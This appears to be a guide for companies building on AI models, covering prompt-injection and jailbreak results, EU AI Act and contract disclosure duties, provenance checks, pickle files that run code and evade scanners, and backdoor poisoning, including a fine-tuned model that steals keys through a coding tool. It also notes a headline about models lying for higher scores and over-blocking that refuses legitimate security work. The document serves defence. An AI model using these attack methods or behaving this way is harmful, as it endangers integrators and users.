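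Anthropic and OpenAI both publish prompt-injection and jailbreak results, but in different ways. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic broke its results down by type of product, number of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the model while it operated a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without added safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. An integrator whose product lets outsiders try repeatedly therefore cannot rely on the safeguards alone, and also has to limit either the number of attempts or what the model can do.

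Anthropic's May 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how much configuration affects the success rate of attacks. When the model operated a browser with extended reasoning on, 31.5 per cent of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, VentureBeat reports. With safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test environments. An integrator building its own browser assistant on this model needs to check whether it gets the same safeguards. If it does not, it should plan for 31.5 per cent of attempts to succeed.

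The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on the next model, Claude Opus 5, also failed in all 129 scenarios. With 129 scenarios, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a broader test by Gray Swan, 2.0 per cent of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

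Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. It also discloses that Anthropic tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, and that in these tests Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreaks that got past its cyber safeguards, but it temporarily set those safeguards to block more than usual. An integrator that builds security software should therefore expect more refusals of legitimate work until Anthropic reduces the number of false alarms.

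OpenAI has tended to report *robustness scores*, where higher is better. VentureBeat criticised OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 because its only prompt-injection test used known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. The GPT-6 Astra card has separate sections for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection. According to the news article *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection.

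The second score is equivalent to an attack success rate of 2.87 per cent. If that rate is for single attempts, and every attempt has the same independent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 25 per cent of the time. If it already counts the best of many attempts, the model is much stronger than that. An integrator therefore needs to know the attempt count. It also needs to know how difficult the attacks were, because Wallace and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A score close to 100 per cent on such a test no longer helps an integrator choose between recent models.

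OpenAI does disclose setbacks. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. An integrator planning to upgrade from GPT-6 should rerun its jailbreak tests first.

The table shows where the two developers' documents address the fields. A document listed for a field may not cover everything an integrator would ask about it.

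| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version and configuration | Reasoning on and off (Opus 4.8) | A new card for updated models (GPT-6 Sol and Luna) |
| Threat model | An adaptive attacker that combines techniques known to work (Claude for Chrome) | A threat-modelling section that includes biological and chemical misuse (GPT-6.2) |
| Attacks run | Prompt injection in four kinds of product (Opus 4.6) | Static and multi-turn jailbreaks; prompt injection (GPT-6 Astra) |
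| Attempts and results | Success rates at 1 and 200 attempts (Opus 4.6) | Robustness scores (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol) |
| Defences active | Results with and without safeguards (Opus 4.6 and 4.8) | A section on safeguards (GPT-6.2) |
| Known weaknesses | Fewer refusals of malicious requests (Opus 5.5) | A decline in jailbreak resistance (GPT-6.2) |
| Changes over time | A dated changelog (Opus 4.5) | A change log (GPT-6.2) |

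The Claude for Chrome entry refers to a browser extension. Anthropic published its test results for the model alone, the model with the original safeguards, and the model with improved safeguards. This is a good way to fill in the defences field, because the reader can see what each layer contributes.

OpenAI's threat modelling of biological and chemical misuse concerns dangers to the public, but an integrator also needs to know about attackers who target its own product, such as a fraudster who sends an email to an AI assistant. The integrator also needs lapse conditions, which specify when to stop relying on a security result. A changelog doesn't replace them. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 helps returning readers by correcting a benchmark figure and a statement about training data, but it doesn't include such conditions.

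### What is known about open-weight models

Outside testers provide some of the most useful figures for open-weight models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures the chance that at least one of 15 different indirect prompt injections succeeds. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists success rates of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 2.3 per cent. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and draws its own conclusions, though it developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia.

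Even a figure this low depends on the test, since Kurakin and colleagues' stronger attackers succeeded in about a third of their scenarios on the same model. Integrators planning to use Kimi K3.1 Pro should assume that injections will succeed, and those planning to use Gemini 4 Argon should still ask what a more persistent attacker could do.

The tests that suppliers choose can also hide weaknesses. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) compares automated single-message attacks on eight open-weight models with attacks made over longer conversations. Cisco, where the researchers work, reports that the conversations succeeded 2 to 10 times as often. Cisco sells AI security products and so benefits from alarming results, but a supplier can easily repeat the comparison. A model card that reports only single-message tests could understate the success rate of attacks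 on a chatbot several times over.

A refusal rate measured on the released version of an open-weight model doesn't show what the model will do after someone fine-tunes it for harm. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model, to find out whether an attacker could raise its biological or cyber abilities to a dangerous level. This is the right test for misuse by someone who downloads the weights, but an integrator whose product reads untrusted web pages still needs a prompt-injection test.

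Few suppliers do as much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposes four criteria for evaluations that account for the particular risks of releasing weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The criteria cover only evaluation, so a supplier whose models fail them may still document its training data or known attacks well.

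An older survey by Liang and colleagues, cited by Appel, suggests that the gaps extend beyond evaluation. They analysed 32,111 model cards, and fewer than half of the models they studied had a card. Suppliers most often filled in the sections on training and citation, while fewer than 20 per cent of the cards had anything under risks, limitations and biases. The survey includes many hobby projects and predates the current models, so it is weak evidence about the best-known suppliers. But the small, specialised classifiers that an integrator might download from a public repository may well have the same gaps.

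*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that suppliers may have little incentive to be open about how they manage these risks, and calls for standardised public documentation. Integrators can provide part of that incentive by treating an empty field in the documentation as a failed test when they choose between models.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Appel acknowledges that security documentation could help attackers, particularly when the model is public. If it lists the attacks the supplier tested, attackers can start with the ones left out. If it gives a filter's exact threshold, they know how far to tone down a request, and if it includes a working jailbreak, they can copy it. Suppliers also worry that customers or courts will read a list of known weaknesses as an admission of negligence.

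Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that critics once made the same argument against open-source software. Publishing the code led people to find more flaws and developers to fix them faster, which made the software more secure overall. For AI, they would publish the design, the evaluation methods and the general hazards, but share red-team prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing defences only through trusted channels.

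The comparison with open source is limited because a software developer can usually fix a flaw soon after learning of it, whereas a supplier may be unable to stop a kind of jailbreak without retraining the model, and can't update copies that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a weaker one to withhold an attack success rate, because attackers can test the model themselves, and an integrator who doesn't know the rate may give the model too much access. Keeping a defence's design secret does help a little, as it did for MELON, but MELON protected people poorly even then, failing three times out of four.

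Suppliers can therefore divide the documentation into levels of access:

| Level | Who can read it | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Anyone | Versions, threat models, attacks run and omitted, attempt counts, overall results, names and operators of defences, kinds of attack known to work, origin of the model, lapse conditions, contact |
| Confidential | Integrators that have signed an agreement | Results for each scenario, grader instructions, details of unfixed weaknesses, fuller records of training data and access |
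| Restricted | Vetted testers and the few integrators that need it | Working attacks, filter thresholds, detailed designs of the defences |

At the restricted level, the supplier has to check who receives a working attack and why they need it. A confidentiality agreement is not enough, because a hosted model may have many thousands of customers and a criminal can become one of them. Small integrators may never get access beyond the public level, so the public documentation should contain enough for them to choose safe settings without seeing an exploit.

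OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b is an example of restricted access. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI gave it and other outside reviewers an early draft of the fine-tuning study, with methods and preliminary results. METR then published a review of the methods and stated that it had not examined the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. Without that statement, a customer might have taken METR's involvement as approval of the whole model.

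Confidentiality can also hide bad results, so the public documentation should list every test the supplier ran, including those whose details are confidential, and state how many known attacks remain unfixed. An integrator that reads "three unfixed prompt-injection attacks; details under agreement" can ask for the details or keep the model away from untrusted documents until the supplier has fixed the attacks.

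## What laws, standards and contracts oblige suppliers to disclose

A supplier usually breaks no law by leaving the fields about attacks in its documentation empty. The EU's AI Act requires some suppliers to attack their own models and record the results, but those records go mainly to a regulator. An integrator normally has to negotiate access to them in a contract, and many integrators are too small to do so.

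### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to a note by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The Act has separate rules for models and for finished systems. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. A *high-risk AI system* serves a sensitive purpose, such as choosing job applicants, or keeps a regulated product such as a lift safe. If a software house builds a CV-scoring product on a bought language model, the model's supplier must follow the rules for general-purpose models, and the software house those for high-risk systems. The Act calls the employer that uses the product its *deployer*.

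The table shows who receives evidence about attacks under each provision. It uses the consolidated text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by Osborne Clarke, also a law firm.

| Provision | What it requires | Who receives the evidence | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 53 and Annex XII | A description of a general-purpose model, with no attack results | Integrators | 2 August 2025 |
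| Article 55 and Annex XI | Adversarial testing of the most capable models, with a description of the methods and results | The regulator, on request | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 13 and 15 | Resistance to attack, and a statement of the level tested | The deployer of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 25(2) | Known limitations, failure modes and access for testing | An integrator that turns a bought system into a high-risk one | Same dates |
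| Article 25(4) | A written agreement on the necessary information and access | An integrator that builds a high-risk system | Same dates |

### General-purpose models

Article 53 obliges the supplier of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build on it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists eleven items that the documentation must contain at a minimum, including the model's intended tasks, release date, size, maximum input length and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. None of the items covers attacks, test results or known weaknesses. A supplier can therefore complete Annex XII without telling the integrator how often an instruction hidden in a prompt succeeds.

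The list is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires documentation that gives integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables them to meet their own duties under the Act. An integrator could argue that a 25 per cent success rate for prompt injection is a limitation, and this argument will become stronger once integrators have to show that their high-risk systems resist attack. A supplier could answer that the same article protects its trade secrets.

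Suppliers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk to society, have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that lead to this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single calculations. Article 55 requires these suppliers to conduct and document adversarial testing. Annex XI requires a detailed description of their evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, of their red teaming.

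This documentation is much closer to what an integrator needs, but the supplier prepares it for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office receives the technical documentation on request, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to request it on their behalf. Integrators have no equivalent right. Suppliers must also report serious incidents involving these models to the AI Office without undue delay, but Article 55 does not require them to warn customers.

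Even if an integrator obtained the Annex XI results, it might not learn what it needs to know, because Article 55 requires testing for systemic risks, not for attacks on the integrator's own product.

Suppliers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its transparency chapter covers Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to every general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter covers the rest of Annex XI, including adversarial testing.

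The code adds a standard form and a deadline that integrators can use. The form marks which entries go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to integrators. A supplier that has signed the transparency chapter promises to answer an integrator's request for further necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The integrator can use such a request to ask about attacks, and should explain why it needs each answer to understand the model's limitations or to comply with the Act.

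Signatories to the safety and security chapter also publish summaries of their risk reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, so a published summary need not include any attack success rates.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. Suppliers whose models were on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

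Some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the supplier must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A supplier that publishes its weights but forbids commercial use probably doesn't qualify either, so an integrator should read the licence before concluding that it has no right to documentation.

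An integrator that fine-tunes a model may legally become the supplier of a new one. *AI and accountability*, a note from the law firm A&O Shearman in early 2025, described the amount of fine-tuning needed as uncertain. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggested a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, a level few integrators will approach.

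### High-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, security measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article doesn't name prompt injection, although a hidden instruction is an attempt to alter a system's output. It sets no maximum attack success rate.

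Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to state in the instructions for use the level of robustness and cybersecurity it tested, and any known circumstances that could affect that level. This helps an organisation that buys a finished system. An integrator that builds one must write the instructions itself, and needs evidence from the model's supplier to do so.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the integrator and anyone who supplies a component to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that this covers any third party whose tools, services or components end up in a high-risk system. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the list.

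The two parties still have to agree on what is necessary. An integrator can argue from Article 15 that if its CV product must resist manipulated inputs, it needs to know how the model behaved when tested on such inputs and which filters were running. A supplier may reply that a general system card is enough, and the paragraph does not settle the dispute.

Article 25(2) covers an integrator that buys a finished system and changes its purpose, such as by turning a general document assistant into a tool for screening job applicants. The integrator then takes over the provider's duties. Since the Omnibus, the original supplier's duty to cooperate expressly includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the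 terms of use could be enough, so integrators should look for it before they buy.

The Omnibus also adds breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The new entry refers to "providers and operators", so authorities could fine both a small integrator that never obtained a written agreement and the supplier that refused one. It is less clear whether they could fine the supplier of a specialised classifier, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, and a classifier delivered as weights alone may be neither.

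None of these duties applies yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. According to Council of the EU slides on the Omnibus proposal, no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will stay outside them until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A software house that launches its CV product in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design may therefore never be able to use Article 25 to get evidence from its supplier.

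Many products fall outside these rules. The Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank that licenses a model to flag suspicious payments can't rely on Article 25. The bank has no right to Annex XII documentation either, because the fraud model isn't general-purpose.

Unlike the open-source exemption in Article 53, the one in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. Somebody who publishes a small image classifier under a free licence does not have to make agreements with its users. The supplier of a free language model, however, falls under Article 25(4) even if Article 53 exempts it from Annex XII. The Act doesn't explain how such a supplier is to reach a written agreement with every integrator that downloads the weights.

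Integrators may also receive a declaration of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, instead of test results. A high-risk system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, under a paragraph that the Omnibus added to Article 42. The declaration doesn't include how many attacks the testers tried or how many succeeded.

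### Voluntary standards and guidance

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (January 2025) comes closest to giving integrators the evidence they need. It requires ("shall") developers to test the security of every model they release and to tell the organisation that operates the system about threats they could not resolve. It only recommends ("should") that they share their test findings. For example, a developer must disclose an unresolved prompt-injection problem but is only advised to disclose how often the attack worked.

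The code also requires the organisation that operates the system to justify in writing any choice of a poorly documented model, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. The organisation must also rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. ETSI, a European standards body, developed the code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the code's 13 principles. An integrator can cite the standard in a contract, but should change "should share" to "shall share" in the contract's wording.

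The other instruments are mostly advice to buyers on what to ask for. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance of October 2025 lists questions for buyers to ask vendors and recommends audit rights, but vendors do not have to answer. The US health sector's April 2026 guide to third-party AI is also voluntary. A hospital can use terms from it, but they bind a supplier only once both have signed a contract that includes them.

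NIST is adapting its general security frameworks to AI. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework. Under outcome GV.SC-05 of that framework, an organisation writes its supply-chain security requirements into its contracts. NIST is also preparing *control overlays*, which select and adjust items from its catalogue of security controls for particular uses of AI. The catalogue's control SA-11 is useful to an integrator whether or not an overlay selects it. Under SA-11, the buyer requires the developer to test the system and to produce the results and evidence that the tests took place. An integrator that copies SA-11 into a contract should add that the developer must hand over the evidence, because the control only requires the developer to produce it.

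The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides responsibilities between model suppliers, application builders and customers in its AI Controls Matrix. The first version, from July 2025, contained 243 control objectives, and version 1.1 followed in June 2026. Suppliers can describe which controls they have in a questionnaire based on the matrix, which saves buyers from writing their own and makes suppliers easier to compare. But a supplier can truthfully answer that it tests its models against attack without disclosing that most of the attacks succeeded, so the buyer should ask for the test report behind each answer.

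### Contract terms that fill the gaps

The terms below address what the law and the standards leave out. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Term | What to write into the contract |
| --- | --- |
| Test evidence | The supplier delivers complete security documentation before signature and with each new version. It may write "not tested" but may not leave a field blank. |
| Model changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its filters or its default settings, and keeps the old version running for another 90 days. |
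| Vulnerabilities | The supplier warns the integrator within 72 hours of confirming an attack that affects its configuration, and proposes a temporary protection. |
| Permission to test | Named accounts may attack the model, including with automated and adaptive attacks, and the supplier won't suspend them for it. |
| Audit | Once a year, and after any serious incident, an independent auditor may examine training-data records, access logs and test records. |
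| Liability | The supplier compensates the integrator for losses caused by false documentation or a late warning, up to a stated limit. |

A supplier can promise that it ran the tests as described, listed every test, and knows of no successful attacks beyond those it has disclosed. The integrator can check these promises later, and a false one is a clear breach of contract. The integrator should not ask for a guarantee that a language model resists attack, because no honest supplier can give one.

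The clause on model changes needs an exception for emergency fixes so that a supplier doesn't have to wait 30 days before blocking a working attack. The supplier can then make the change at once and notify the integrator the same day.

Contracts can model their deadlines for reporting vulnerabilities on the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. It is doubtful whether this duty covers a new jailbreak of a hosted model. The contract should therefore define a vulnerability to include any repeatable jailbreak or prompt injection that succeeds more often than the documentation states. Otherwise, the supplier could classify the attack as ordinary model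 behaviour and not report it.

Many suppliers forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, so an integrator needs written permission before running an adaptive test. The permission should specify the accounts, the period and the number of queries, and exclude other customers' data. It should also let the integrator keep the test results and share them with its own customers.

Audit rights are most valuable for training data and access to the weights, which an integrator can't examine by querying the model. If a supplier won't admit every customer's auditor, a reasonable compromise is one independent audit whose report goes to all customers. The report should state what the auditor was allowed to see.

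Liability clauses often give less protection than they appear to. Suppose an integrator pays €20,000 a year for a model, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to twelve months' fees. An attacker uses a hidden instruction to extract customer records, and the integrator loses €400,000. It can recover at most 5 per cent of that from the supplier. If it has promised its own customers full compensation, it bears the difference. A&O Shearman's note calls companies caught between upstream and downstream contracts in this way the "squeezed middle". The integrator should compare the supplier's liability limit with its own before signing either contract.

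The same problem occurs further up the chain. A supplier that fine-tuned another company's model can only pass on what that company told it. CERRE notes that real AI value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. The integrator should have its supplier name the companies behind the model, pass on their warnings, and list any of the integrator's questions that those companies refused to answer.

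### Small buyers and users of free weights

A bank that spends millions a year with a supplier may obtain most of these terms. A firm with 15 employees usually must accept the supplier's standard terms or go elsewhere, and someone who downloads free weights often has no contract beyond the licence. The table is a judgement of what each can typically expect.

| Term | Small buyer on standard terms | User of free weights |
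| --- | --- | --- |
| Test evidence | Public documentation, and whatever the law requires | Public documentation, if there is any |
| Notice of changes | The notice that every customer receives | Not needed, because the copy changes only when its user replaces it |
| Vulnerability warnings | General announcements | None guaranteed |
| Permission to test | Public testing programmes, within their rules | Seldom needed for tests on the user's own copy |
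| Audit | No individual right | Full access to the files, none to the training records |
| Liability | The supplier's standard limit | Usually none |

Free model weights come with almost no promises from the supplier. The Apache 2.0 licence, common for open-weight models, provides the work "as is" and excludes most liability. Users can test the model as thoroughly as they like and decide when to update it. They can also get a contract by buying the same model from a hosting company, but they should check what it covers, because a host may guarantee uptime without accepting responsibility for how the model responds to an attack.

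Small buyers have some rights that don't depend on their size. A supplier of a general-purpose model must give them the Annex XII documentation unless an exemption applies, and a signatory to the code of practice should answer their further questions within 14 days. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for agreements under Article 25(4), which a small integrator could propose and the supplier couldn't easily dismiss as unreasonable. Trade associations and public purchasing bodies can negotiate one set of terms for many members, or pay for one independent test and share the results.

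The Omnibus lets smaller companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation of their own high-risk systems, but those systems must still resist attack under Article 15. A small integrator may therefore have to prove as much as a large one with much less information from its supplier. If it can't get the missing information from the supplier or its own tests, it should choose another model or a use that gives the model less power.

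## Checking where a model came from and whether it hides a backdoor

An integrator that downloads a model can check, without the supplier's help, whether it has the file the supplier released and whether opening that file could run hostile code. Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. For example, somebody may have trained a CV-scoring model to favour applicants from a certain college. A model that passes one of these checks may still fail the others. The supplier's genuine file may contain a program that steals passwords, because somebody broke into the supplier's systems before the release. A file that contains only numbers, with no code to run, may still hold a backdoor.

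### Is this the file the supplier released?

SHA-256, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single byte of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same string. An integrator can calculate the hash of its download and compare it with the hash the supplier published. This reveals a damaged download or a file that somebody swapped on a mirror site. It doesn't help if an attacker controls the page that displays the hash, because the attacker can then replace both the file and the hash.

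A digital signature solves this problem. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. For a model, the procedure has five steps:

1. The supplier calculates a hash for every file in the release, including settings, code and the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens), and puts the hashes in a list.
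2. The supplier signs the list with its private key.
3. The integrator gets the public key from somewhere other than the download page, such as the contract.
4. The integrator checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. It rejects the release if a file is missing, altered or unlisted.
5. The integrator stores the approved files in its own repository, and each server repeats the check before loading them.

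The list has to cover adapters and the tokeniser as well as the base weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter, a small file of additional weights, can change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay the same. A tampered tokeniser can change how the model splits up dangerous text.

Many models come without a signature. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) report in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, that Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing models, let developers sign their uploads with GPG keys, but few did. They suspect that managing the keys was too much work. They recommend Sigstore, which replaces the permanent key with a short-lived certificate tied to an account and records each signature in a public log. Some suppliers now sign their models routinely.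 NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* states that the company signs every model in its NIM range so that customers can detect unauthorised changes before deployment.

A valid signature identifies the signer, who may not be the party the integrator expects. An attacker can open an account with a name similar to a well-known laboratory's and sign a tampered copy, and the signature will pass. The integrator should therefore decide which signer to accept before downloading anything.

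Customers of an online service have no model file to hash, so they depend on the supplier's version identifier and their own tests. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent over three months. Customers had no changelog and no way to return to the earlier version.

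### Records of how the model was made

A provenance record is a signed statement of what went into a model and how it was made. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish it from a bill of materials, which lists only what a product contains. For a model, the record would include the base model, datasets, training code and settings, and the hashes of the input and output files.

These hashes let an integrator follow a model through several organisations. Suppose a laboratory releases a base model, a company fine-tunes it to read CVs, and a volunteer publishes a quantised copy. Each organisation's output hash should match the next one's input hash. If the base model hash in the company's record differs from the hash of the laboratory's release, either somebody changed the model in between or the company started from another version.

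An integrator can repeat some of these steps itself. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, converting a model between file formats typically gives the same output every time, so the integrator can convert the original and compare hashes. It can also quantise the verified original instead of trusting the volunteer's copy.

Running the same training twice does not give identical weights, so nobody can confirm a supplier's account by repeating the training and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a matching hash does not show whether the supplier trained the model as its record describes. If a contractor slipped poisoned examples into the training data, the supplier may sign the resulting model in good faith, and the hash and signature checks will still pass.

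Ordinary software has the same weakness. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which Chaudhuri and colleagues describe, intruders hid a Trojan horse in the company's update process, and it reached thousands of companies and the US government. The updates carried SolarWinds' valid signature. But a reviewer could rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the released version, which is not possible for a trained model.

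The records also work poorly for models derived from several others. Developers often merge two models or train one on another's answers, and Cesarano and Monperrus find that SLSA and in-toto, the existing frameworks for software provenance, can't represent these relationships. The records also don't show where a model was used afterwards. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that nothing in the current ecosystem connects a vulnerable model to the applications built on it, so its researchers had to combine several unconnected data sources to trace the spread. An integrator that learns a model was tampered with will therefore have to rely on its own list of the products that use that model.

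### Is the file safe to load?

Python, the language most AI developers use, has a format named pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and one kind of instruction calls a function by name. A normal model file uses this instruction to create the arrays that hold the weights, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs a command on the computer. The command runs while the file is loading, with all the permissions of whoever loaded the file.

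Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on the public hub Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

Hubs scan uploads for such files. Most scanners read the instructions without running them and look for functions known to be dangerous. They can't reject every function call, because harmless files need some, so an attacker can search for a dangerous function missing from the scanner's list. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle data was deliberately broken after the hostile instructions. Python follows the instructions in order, so the attack ran before the error appeared, and the hub's scanner failed to flag the files. Help Net Security quotes researchers at F5 Labs, part of a network-security company, warning against treating a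 hub's scan as a guarantee of safety.

Safer formats contain no instructions to execute. A file in Hugging Face's safetensors format begins with the name, type, size and position of each array, and the rest is numbers that the loading software copies into memory. If a supplier offers only pickle, the integrator can convert the file on an isolated machine with no network connection or stored passwords, keep the converted file and erase the machine.

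A safe weight file can still come with unsafe code. Some models need their own Python code, which the hub stores beside the weights, and the loading software may have an option to run it. The integrator should leave this option off or review the code as it would any other program.

Converting a file also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The new file contains the same numbers, including any that form a backdoor.

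### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

An experiment published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged researchers' assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every size, although they made up only about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

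An attacker who can publish 250 web pages could therefore threaten a model of any size in that range. Producing gibberish is harmless, though, and may be easier to teach a model than stealing. The experiment also does not show whether the required number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning gives an attacker more direct control and can do more harm. In the October 2026 report *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the security company ProjectDiscovery describes adding a backdoor to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The company fine-tuned the model on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned, and connected it to OpenAI's Codex CLI, which lets a model run commands on a developer's computer. The model attempted the attack in all 50 prompts that contained the trigger and did the normal task correctly in all 50 that didn't. When the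 company tried the whole attack, the model sent out the project's passwords and keys. The work cost less than $50.

ProjectDiscovery tested only 50 prompts of each kind, so the model could still misbehave on up to about 6 per cent of ordinary prompts, at 95 per cent confidence. The company also connected the model directly to Codex, so the result doesn't show how often an enforcement point between them would have stopped the theft. It sells security testing and benefits when people worry about such attacks. Even so, the test shows that a backdoor can do real damage through an ordinary coding tool and that the attacker needs little money.

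ProjectDiscovery sees its results as consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant across model sizes, but the results support that finding only weakly. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 15 poisoned examples and the larger model needed 125, but the larger model also had a harder task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the task.

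A backdoor's trigger can be a concept or the length of the input, as well as a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the same backdoor in five open models, triggered by a concept. The model recognises the concept from many small cues, so there is no fixed text to search for. Such triggers are harder to train, and the model may learn the wrong cue. Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo used input length as the trigger, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). Their attack, MetaBackdoor, needed as few as 90 poisoned examples. In one demonstration, simply continuing the conversation past 700 tokens made the model try to email it to an outsider in 75 per cent of trials.

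MetaBackdoor also survived retraining. After substantial further training on an unrelated task, it still worked about 40 per cent of the time.

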